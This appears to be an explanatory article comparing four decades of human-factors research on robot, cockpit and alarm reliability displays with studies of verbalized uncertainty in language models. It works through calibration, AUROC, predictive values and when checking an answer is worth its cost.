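# Robot Reliability Displays and Verbalized Uncertainty in Language-Model Agents: Which Lessons Carry Over

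## Reliability displays, verbalized uncertainty and the case for comparing them

A reliability display is any signal that an automated system or robot uses to show its operator how likely it is to be right, or to succeed at what it is about to do. The signal can be a bar, a colour, a percentage, a spoken word or a sentence on a screen. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tested such displays since the 1980s, first on alarms and later on cockpit decision aids and remotely operated robots.

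Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give users something similar. An answer can include a statement such as "90% confident" or "not sure". Researchers call such a statement *verbalized uncertainty*, whether it is written in words or as a number. A *hedge* is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", which weakens a claim without giving a number.

Reliability displays and verbalized uncertainty are both meant to help users catch an automated system's mistakes, which users often can't recognize from the output alone. A *confidence cue*, meaning a signal about one particular output or action rather than the system's average record, could show them where to look harder. Human-factors researchers have studied for about forty years whether such cues do this, and designers of language models would avoid a lot of trial and error if the findings carried over.

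### Two scenes

An operator at a command post might be supervising a distant unmanned vehicle that has to cross rough ground. Her map shows the terrain the vehicle has already covered and leaves the rest dark. A line of text above the map reads, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." She can let the vehicle drive itself, take the controls, or call the mission off. She is also answering radio messages, so every look at the map takes attention away from them.

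The line about the green robot comes from an experiment in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online and paired each with a simulated robot in a grid full of obstacles, debris and craters. For each layout, the robot's software ran 100 simulations of the trip, compared the outcomes above a set threshold with those below it, and converted the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

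Participants could earn up to 5 points towards a bonus on each task. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they called the task off, and 0.1 for every move in manual mode. Driving the full 30-move length of the grid by hand therefore lost them 3 points. Assuming the participant would have avoided every crater, letting the robot drive the whole way gave a higher expected score only if its chance of ending in a crater was below 60%. A cue that correctly shows whether a task's risk is above or below 60% helps the participant score more.

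Those participants had no radio to answer. The second task comes from cockpit research. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a target while an automated alert monitored a traffic display in the corner of the screen for aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right about 75% of the time. In some sessions it had a middle level for doubtful cases, signaled by an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic". The pilots were told to give the joystick task slightly more priority than the traffic.

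Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. The assistant answers "one month" and adds, "I'm fairly sure, but check this." She can rely on the answer and write to her landlord, look up the clause in her contract, or ignore the assistant and call an advice line. Nobody has told her how often the assistant is right when it says it is fairly sure, and she may not remember whether its last ten answers came with the same words.

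The assistant may also be a *language-model agent*, a language model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it might search the tenant's e-mail for the contract, draft the notice and send it. Its stated confidence can concern a single step or the whole job, and the agent may express it when nobody is watching.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain taken from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the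 automation and intend to use it, but not have the time to switch it on. Lee and See also separate trust from other influences on reliance, including the operator's confidence in her own skill and her *workload*, the demand that all of her current tasks make on attention and time.

Here, reliance means acting on a system's output without either checking it or doing the task oneself. Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong. Underreliance is rejecting outputs that are right, or needlessly redoing them. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly the same failures, and reserve *overtrust* and *distrust* for the attitude. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected the automated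 controllers. They acknowledge that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, since people can rely on a system to varying degrees. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) still describes the aim as appropriate reliance on AI recommendations.

Experiments with robots give some reason to distinguish trust as an attitude from behaviour. In the study by Conlon and colleagues, teams failed significantly fewer tasks when the robot gave an accurate report than when it gave none, but their scores on a trust questionnaire rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The questionnaire asked about the robot's performance, and Conlon and colleagues suspect that participants considered its driving but not its reports. *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by the roboticist Holly Yanco,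 lists similar results from a study that gave feedback to robot operators: no difference in trust, a better division of control between person and robot, and more workload. That study had 16 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a difference in trust.

Readers of this literature have to watch the labels. Conlon and colleagues also computed what they call objective trust, from the number of moves $a$ that each party made:

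$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

The measure runs from −1, where the participant made every move, to +1, where the robot made them all. By Lee and See's definitions, it measures reliance, regardless of what it is called.

Alarm research complicates this by splitting reliance in two. A 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, pointed to two separate dimensions in users' trust in warnings, and Meyer later built a framework on the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. People *comply* when they act because the alarm has gone off. They *rely*, in this narrower sense, when they stay passive because it is silent. As Wickens and Colcombe explain, false alarms weaken compliance, because operators learn to respond late or not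 at all, while misses weaken reliance, because operators go back to watching the raw data themselves. Making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, so operators may rely on it more and comply with it less.

Here, "reliance" refers to both responses unless otherwise noted, since in both cases the person accepts the system's output as it stands. The distinction has a loose counterpart in conversation with a language model, where a hedge works a little like an alarm and an answer without a hedge works a little like silence.

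### From likelihood alarms to chatbots

Wickens and Colcombe trace the case for graded alarms to 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods and to a spoken-alarm experiment that Sorkin and two colleagues published in 1988. These *likelihood alarms* have two or more levels that show how probable the signalled event is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. Dangerous events are rare, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch nearly all of them will also go off for many harmless ones. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts, well over half of the alarms may be false. Operators who get that many false alarms start to ignore the alarms. Graded alarms could, in principle, let them save their attention for the strong warnings.

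In the 2000s the idea moved from alarms to decision aids. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots a continually updated reading of an aid's confidence in its handling of in-flight icing. The idea then reached robots. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, observed that little was known about how a robot's confidence feedback interacts, moment by moment, with an operator's trust and with how the operator allocates control. They also objected that researchers usually measured trust after a run, which hides how it changed during the run.

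By 2017 there were enough kinds of signal to justify a general term. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you \[...\] that it's going to be all right*, proposed *assurance* for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. In his running example, an unmanned vehicle has to escape a pursuer through a road network and reports to its operator the probability that its plan will succeed. The report affects the operator's trust, which affects the operator's commands and therefore what the vehicle does next. Israelsen meant the term to cover agents from thermostats to HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so it also applies to a chatbot's "fairly sure".

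Research on verbalized uncertainty in language models began separately and later. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found 53 relevant papers, the earliest from 2022. Two of those first papers set the pattern for later work. Lin and colleagues asked a model to state its confidence as a percentage, then trained it further so that its percentages better matched how often it was right. Mielke and colleagues trained a second program to predict how confident the model should be and used the prediction to steer the model's wording.

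Ulmer and colleagues draw on this history to distinguish two forms of verbalized uncertainty. In the first, the wording communicates an estimate that a separate method has produced. In the second, the model produces the estimate and the wording together when someone asks how sure it is. The first is close to the simulated robot, whose sentence reported the outcome of 100 trial runs. The second has no obvious equivalent among the displays described so far, all of which relied on some computation that an engineer could inspect.

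Since about 2024, experiments have shown users such statements and recorded what they do. These experiments provide the evidence to compare with four decades of work on displays.

### The argument for transfer

Lee and See also faced a transfer problem, since much of what they knew about trust came from research on relationships between people. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan that shows how such a transfer can go wrong. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was a human operator but was in fact the same controller. Participants who thought they themselves came across as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this belief made no difference when they could delegate to the automatic controller.

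A language model is a machine that talks like a person, so it is not obvious which body of findings should apply to it. The list below is a rough reconstruction of the argument for applying the findings about displays. It gives the premises someone would have to accept to reach that conclusion, and no author cited here puts the argument in this form.

1. The user of a language model faces the same choice as the operator of a robot or an alarm: accept the output, check it, or take over.
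2. The confidence cue carries information about errors.
3. People change their reliance in response to the cue.
4. They read the cue as it is meant, so that "fairly sure" conveys to them about the likelihood that it stands for.
5. They notice the cue and can afford to act on it.

So findings about reliability displays should hold for verbalized uncertainty.

Any of these five premises can fail while the others hold. For example, a user may not be able to choose between relying on the system and taking over. The vehicle's operator can take the controls because she knows how to drive. But as Ulmer and colleagues point out, people who ask a chatbot for information often lack the knowledge to judge the answers. They may be unable to take over, and checking an answer means finding another source.

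A cue can also look informative without carrying any information. For some participants, Conlon and colleagues deliberately generated the robot's sentence by drawing at random from the five labels. The sentence appeared in the same place on the screen but had no connection with the craters ahead. The value of such a cue is usually measured by calibration (80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right) and discrimination (the cue separates right outputs from wrong ones).

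Some people get good information and still carry on as before. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes a lot when the automation's capability changes, while other people's hardly changes at all. According to studies that Wickens and Colcombe cite, operators may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

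Lee and See summarize research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while software that used phrases like "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. If readers take "perhaps" as a sign of the software's personality, they may not read it as a statement of probability.

The operator with the radio may also never look at the line above her map, or she may see it and believe it but be unable to spare the half minute she needs to act on it. The extra workload in Yanco's list is a reason for caution here, because a display meant to help an operator divide her attention also takes some of it.

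The comparison may still be useful if one of its premises fails. If a language model's stated confidence carried little information and people followed it anyway, the relevant precedent would be the participants who received randomly drawn reports, rather than the experiments with accurate robots.

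## What a confidence cue must tell its user

A confidence cue can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse, and a user deciding whether to check an answer needs some of both.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system answers a set of questions and gives each answer a confidence $C$ between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. By the definition in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the confidence is perfectly calibrated if

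$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C$$

at every level of confidence that the system uses. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a system falls short of this, as the average gap between the two sides:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) - C|\,\big]$$

Researchers can't observe $\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C)$ directly, so they sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and 70% of its answers are correct, the gap is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It depends somewhat on where the researchers set the bin boundaries. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which uses confidence scores to find language models' errors, uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

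For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve itself doesn't matter here, because the area has a plain meaning, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) spells out. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

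$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means that ordering answers by confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so if a well-calibrated system halved its confidence numbers, its AUROC would stay the same but its calibration would become much worse.

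A low ECE on its own can mislead. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can look well calibrated, yet its user learns nothing about which answers are likely to be wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar case in Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about images. It compares the confidence the model states when asked with a confidence signal taken from inside the model. On clean images the model is right 99% of the time and both signals are nearly always high, so they look alike on a plot of confidence against accuracy. However, the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal signal.

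Conversely, the models in *Know When You're Wrong* distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, but their confidence numbers matched their accuracy poorly.

### When a check is worth its cost

Neither measure includes what the user stands to gain or lose. To include this, let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $L$ what the user loses if nobody catches an error, and $c$ what the user gives up to check an answer. Assume for now that a check always finds any error and that $c$ includes correcting it.

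If the user accepts the answer, she loses $L$ when it is wrong and nothing when it is right, so she loses $(1-p)L$ on average. If she checks, she loses $c$ either way. She should therefore check when

$$(1 - p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The 60% break-even point for the simulated robot in the experiment by Conlon and colleagues came from the same kind of comparison.

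Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A check takes 1 minute and an uncaught error loses the user 4 minutes, so the user should check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Assistant A attaches "80% confident" to every answer. Assistant B attaches "95%" to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and "57.5%" to the other 40, of which 23 are right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
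|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 57 + 23 = 80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Answers the user checks | 0 | 40 |
| Uncaught errors | 20 | 3 |
| Minutes lost | 20 × 4 = 80 | 40 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 52 |

Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but only Assistant B's cue saves the user time. A user who knew only that Assistant A is right 80% of the time would act the same way without its cue. Assistant B's cue saves 28 minutes. A perfect cue, marking all 20 wrong answers and no others, would reduce the loss to 20 minutes.

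B's AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 969, the two tie in 562, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 69. The AUROC is therefore 1,250 / 1,600, or 0.78.

The saving depends on how long checks take and how serious errors are, as well as on the cue. Assistant B's numbers change what the user does only if her threshold lies between 57.5% and 95%. If a check takes 1 minute, an uncaught error must be as bad for her as losing between about 2.4 and 20 minutes. If errors are less serious than that, she should accept everything. If they are more serious, as they might be for the dose of a medicine, she should check everything. In either case B's cue is as useless to her as A's, even though its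 AUROC is still 0.78. To judge whether a cue is good enough, a designer therefore has to find out how serious mistakes are and how long checks take for the people who will use it.

Calibration matters here because the user compares the stated number with a threshold. If the number is inflated, she will check too few answers, even if the cue ranks them well.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the value of discrimination directly. People in their study could rely on their own judgment instead of the AI's, so the rule has a different threshold. A person should accept the AI's answer when, given its stated confidence, it is at least as likely to be right as they are. Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online and showed them three-second animations of falling dots in four colours. Participants picked the most common colour, saw an AI's answer and its confidence on a scale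 from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five AIs for 100 trials and learned the correct answer after every trial.

Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination. Participants' final answers were right 67% of the time when the AI's AUROC was 0.50, and 69%, 73% and 78% of the time when it was 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. Participants with the fifth AI, which was right only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99, also reached 78%. They did significantly better than those with a more accurate AI whose AUROC was 0.89 or less.

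So a system that is wrong more often can be more useful if its confidence shows where it is wrong. Two conditions in this experiment probably helped. Feedback after every trial let participants learn how far to trust the AI's numbers, which the tenant asking about her notice period could not do. Participants also had a reasonable fallback in their own answers, which were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, discrimination makes no difference to a person who can only guess, because she should accept the machine's answer every time.

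### Average reliability and the case at hand

Assistant A's "80%" is an average, and designers of automation have long given operators averages of this kind. McGuirl and Sarter thought this practice partly explained why people misuse decision aids. In their view, an operator who knows only an aid's overall reliability has no way to decide case by case whether to follow it.

A simulator study tested the idea with a neural-network aid for in-flight icing. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. One group learned only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other saw a continually updated confidence reading. Pilots with the updated reading had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

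The reversals fit the arithmetic above. A pilot who knows only the aid's average reliability learns nothing new after a bad response, apart from what she can feel in the controls. If the aid's confidence falls during the approach, she has a new reason to reconsider. The pilots were also experts, so when they doubted the aid, their own judgment was presumably a better guide.

The lesson is harder to apply to alarms than it may seem, because an alarm's performance can be averaged in more than one way, and some of the most relevant-sounding figures are easy to misread.

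### Hit rate and predictive value

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport security officer with a baggage alarm. The alarm goes off for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that don't. One bag in a hundred contains a threat. If the alarm goes off, how likely is it that the bag contains a threat?

It is tempting to answer 95%, but that figure is the *hit rate*, the chance of an alarm given a threat. The officer needs the *predictive value*, the chance of a threat given an alarm. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat and set off 95 alarms. The other 9,900 set off 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16%. In the form of Bayes' rule,

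$$\Pr(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

An alarm's predictive value, unlike its hit rate, depends on how common threats are, so an alarm with the same hit rate in two places can be mostly right in one and mostly wrong in the other. Designers often deliberately widen the gap between hit rate and predictive value. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set an alarm's threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

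Du and colleagues also suggest that, leaving aside the great harm a missed threat could do, the officer need only search about 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. That can't be right as a policy, because she doesn't know which 16. All 100 bags look the same to her, so if one is worth searching, they all are. By the checking rule, she should open every bag that sets off the alarm if missing a threat is more than about six times as bad as doing a search, which it surely is at an airport. She can use the predictive value to estimate how many of those searches will be unnecessary, which matters for staffing but doesn't justify skipping any of them.

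Hit rates also seem to be of little use to people in experiments. Du and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had told operators quite different probabilities and called them all reliability, and thought this might explain the mixed results. In a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson, operators learned roughly what share of faults the automation would catch, and there was no evidence that this helped them. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands instead gave participants in a simulated combat task a predictive value, which was how likely the aid's "unknown" label was to be right, and participants adjusted their trust and reliance for the better. But predictive values didn't help in every experiment. Fletcher and colleagues marked sonar returns with rings that showed how likely each was to be a target, and people became no better at telling targets from noise.

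To compare the probabilities directly, Du and colleagues had 60 university students do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and they checked four photographs from simulated drones and reported any person they saw. A detector helped with the second task by announcing "Danger" or staying silent. The students could see only one task at a time, and each switch between displays took half a second of a ten-second trial. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but the researchers did not tell the students this. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one.

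One group learned the detector's overall success rate. Another learned its two predictive values, which are the chance that there is a threat when the alarm sounds and the chance that there is none when it stays silent. Another learned its hit rate and its *correct-rejection rate*, the chance of silence when there is no threat. Participants had to repeat a practice calculation until they got it right, so they knew what their figures meant.

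| What the group learned | Weaker detector | Stronger detector | Silent trials accepted without a look (weaker / stronger) | Combined score (weaker / stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | alarm 54%, silence 92% | alarm 78%, silence 97% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

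All three groups used the same detectors, but they differed in how often they left the tracking task to look at photographs that the detector had passed as clear. The group given predictive values knew that the weaker detector was right 92% of the time when it raised no alarm, and usually kept tracking. The group that knew only the 74% average looked more than half the time. The group given hit and correct-rejection rates looked most often, tracked worst and had significantly lower combined scores than each of the other two.

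Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. On their view, someone whose detector is right in 97% of silent trials should leave 97% of those trials unchecked. This is the same mistake as with the bags, because the best policy is to check all silent trials or none when the user can't tell them apart.

The conclusion still holds after the correction. The weaker detector missed 2 threats in 26 silent trials, and a correct detection was worth at most 5 points, so looking during silence could gain at most about 0.4 points on average, or about 0.16 with the stronger detector. But looking took the participant away from a tracking task worth up to 10 points. Never looking during silence was probably best, and the group with predictive values came closest to doing that.

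The benefit was also narrower than the table might suggest. What participants were told about the alarm made no significant difference to their trust, how well they detected threats, or how often they reported an alarm without looking at the photographs. Participants given predictive values had combined scores barely higher than those given the overall success rate. Participants said the tracking task was boring, which may explain some of the extra looking. They might have used the figures better if they had known the base rate or seen counts such as "13 of 24 alarms" instead of percentages.

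Users can make a similar mistake with language models. A developer may announce that a model gets 90% of the questions right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. That is the success rate for the benchmark's mix of questions, but a user can easily take it for the chance that the answer in front of her is right. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones. On a benchmark with nine easy questions for every hard one, it scores 89.5%. If a user's questions are half easy and half hard, the model gets 67.5% right overall, and its chance of getting any given hard question right is still 40%. The benchmark score is no more useful to her than the alarm's hit rate is to the officer, unless she knows how her questions differ from the test questions.

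A high hit rate, meaning that a model hedges on most of its errors, is not enough to make its hedges useful, because a model that hedged on everything would have a hit rate of 100%. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, considered a rule for a language-model agent that places puzzle pieces on a person's instructions. Under the rule, the agent would hedge whenever its belief about which piece the person meant was more spread out than usual. It would hedge on 57–68% of wrong placements but also on 41–48% of correct ones, so a hedged placement would be only slightly more likely to be wrong than any other placement.

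The researchers then asked 210 people to judge recorded placements. Of these people, 167 couldn't see the placements and judged from the agent's messages alone. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely but contained no hedges, people accepted 57% of wrong placements and 79% of correct ones. In another version, the researchers used the right answers to add hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only to 74%.

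In a version with the same wording but hedges that followed the agent's own uncertainty, people accepted 50% of wrong placements and 60% of correct ones. Of the 42 placements hedged in this version, 29 (69%) were wrong, which is only slightly higher than the error rate of about 64% for all the placements.

### More false alarms at higher confidence

A cue with good predictive values can still seem to make people worse at their job. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether each image contained an enemy target. After most images, an aid showed its confidence that a target was present as a coloured bar marked 75%, 50% or 25%. Each percentage matched how often the images with that rating contained a target. The remaining images came without the aid,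 and half of them contained a target.

Students reported more targets as the aid's confidence rose, but they also made more false alarms. In clear images with no target, they wrongly reported one 26% of the time at 25% confidence, 40% at 50% and 63% at 75%. Spain and Bliss call this a drawback of showing people the system's confidence, and compare it to *automation bias*, in which people follow an automated cue instead of working through the evidence themselves.

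*Signal detection theory*, the standard account of decisions like this, gives a different reading. It separates how well a person can tell targets from noise, her *sensitivity*, from how much evidence she demands before she reports a target, her *criterion*. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should report a target whenever a target is more likely than not, given everything she knows. Let $\pi$ be the chance of a target before she looks. She should then report one when

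$$\frac{\Pr(\text{image} \mid \text{target})}{\Pr(\text{image} \mid \text{no target})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

At 25% confidence, she should report a target only if the image favours one by more than 3 to 1. At 75%, she should report a target unless the image counts against one by more than 3 to 1. With this lower criterion, she will find more of the real targets but also report more that aren't there. The theory therefore predicts a higher false-alarm rate even when someone uses a well-calibrated cue correctly, so it would take more than that increase to show automation bias.

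Each student in Spain and Bliss's study saw 24 clear images at each level of confidence, so we can calculate the hit rate and the share of correct decisions from the number of reported targets and the false-alarm rate.

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target (of 24) | Targets reported | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Decisions right | Right if the student simply followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
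| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 81% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 59% | 70% | 75% |

Students used the confidence cue too little. They would have made better decisions if they had ignored the image and always reported a target at 75% confidence and never reported one at 25%. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed evidence, an ideal observer with roughly the sensitivity that these rates imply would have had a false-alarm rate of about 3% at 25% confidence and about 90% at 75%. The students' rate rose only from 26% to 63%. Their number of false alarms fell from 4.7 per student to 3.8, because far fewer of the images at 75% had no target.

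Some of the evidence fits automation bias. Students' sensitivity on clear images seems to have been lower at 75% confidence than at 25%, as if they looked less carefully when the aid's confidence was higher. The estimate is rough, because each student saw only six target-free images at the 75% level.

In the same experiment, some students were told that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was an obsolete one. On low-quality images at 50% confidence, those told it was advanced made false alarms 68% of the time and the others 58%, a statistically significant difference. A 50% cue gives no reason to lean either way, and targets were equally common for both groups, so it seems the description itself made students more inclined to see a target. At 75% confidence the rates were 87% and 74%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

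To show that a user relies too much on a language model, an experimenter must show that she accepted answers she should have checked, given their actual chance of being right and how bad an error would be. Someone who follows the checking rule with Assistant B accepts every wrong answer given at 95% confidence and none of those given at 57.5%. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong answers would find that she was far more easily misled at high confidence, and might conclude that the cue had harmed her, even though she loses 28 minutes less than she would with Assistant A.

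### When person and machine fail on the same cases

The checking rule was based on the assumption that a check always finds the error. Often the user can check only against her own judgment, which may be wrong in the same cases as the machine's.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts from census data, such as age and occupation. A model trained on the same data made a prediction too. Some participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and they chose cases so that each participant saw equal numbers at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. Participants first made their own prediction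 and then chose between it and the model's.

The cue affected reliance as its designers intended. When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the confidence figures chose its prediction more often than those who did not. When confidence was low, they chose it hardly more often, or even less often. Participants who did not see the figures relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels. The pattern held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the model before seeing its prediction.

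The confidence cue did not make participants' final predictions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model alone 75%. When the model's confidence was low, participants decided for themselves, but they found those cases hard too. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so the cue could prevent few mistakes. Under the rule from Li and Steyvers, a participant should overrule the model only where she is more likely to be right. On average, the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so participants would have done about as well as they could by always following it, which requires no cue.

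Zhang and colleagues suggest that overlapping errors are a likely explanation, but they did not vary the overlap directly. For half of the participants, they hid marital status from the model to give the person an advantage, but the model's accuracy on held-out data dropped only from 84% to 83%, so the advantage was slight. The contrast with the falling-dots task supports their explanation. Every animation in that task had the same numbers of dots, so there was no obvious class of hard trials on which the person and the AI would both fail. A cue with good discrimination raised accuracy there by about eleven points over a cue with none.

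Assistant B's advantage depends on the same condition. If a check finds only a fraction $f$ of the errors, it saves time on average when $f(1-p)L > c$. For the 40 answers given at 57.5%, with the same $L$ and $c$ as before, $f$ has to be above about 0.59. If the user can spot only half of the 17 errors among those answers, checking all 40 brings her total loss to 86 minutes. If she checked nothing, she would lose 80 minutes, the same as with Assistant A.

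## Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks its errors

Assistant B's confidence numbers were made up, and those of real language models may not track errors as well. The second premise of the argument for transfer is that the cue carries information about errors. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how users respond to the cue, so testing it requires only questions with known answers, a model's answers, and the confidence it expressed in each.

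### A separate estimate or more text

The sentence about the green robot reported an estimate from simulated trips, which was separate from the software that drove the robot. An engineer who doubted the estimate could have compared the simulated trips with actual ones and corrected the simulator without changing the driving software. Engineers can also test displays that report the quality of a sensor's signal or how closely an object matches a stored template.

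When a chatbot says "I'm fairly sure," it usually has not made a separate estimate of how likely it is to be right. The same network generates both the answer and the phrase by choosing likely next words. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

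That is a good reason to suspect that stated confidence is worthless, but it isn't conclusive. A network that learns to predict text may also develop internal signals that differ between reliable and unreliable answers, and those signals may affect its wording. Even according to the position paper, a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar kinds of question, but it gets worse on unfamiliar ones.

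### Four ways to obtain a confidence

Suppose the tenant's assistant has answered "one month". Researchers could get a confidence for that answer in four ways.

Researchers could measure a language model's confidence from its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter serves as the confidence. Free text is harder to score because the same meaning can be worded in different ways. If the model gives "one month" a probability of 45%, "a month" 30% and "1 month" 15%, the most likely wording has a probability of only 45%, but the meaning has a probability of 90%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that companies often withhold these probabilities for their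 commercial models.

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording. The researchers ask the same question 20 times, letting the model choose at random among likely tokens so that its answers can differ, and count how many answers agree in meaning. If 18 of the 20 agree, the confidence is 90%. This method requires 20 extra answers, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Most studies of verbalized uncertainty ask for a number in the prompt, for example "State the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100." They do this because it works with any model and adds only a few words to the output.

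Finally, researchers can look for hedges that the model makes unprompted. These are what the tenant sees if she doesn't ask for a number, but they may be rare. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

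For the tenant's question, the token probability could be 45%, the agreement among samples 90%, and the stated confidence 95%, with no hedge in the answer, even if all four methods worked correctly. Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce the exact wording, and agreement among samples measures how stable the meaning is. The stated number and the hedge also depend on how people in the training data express certainty.

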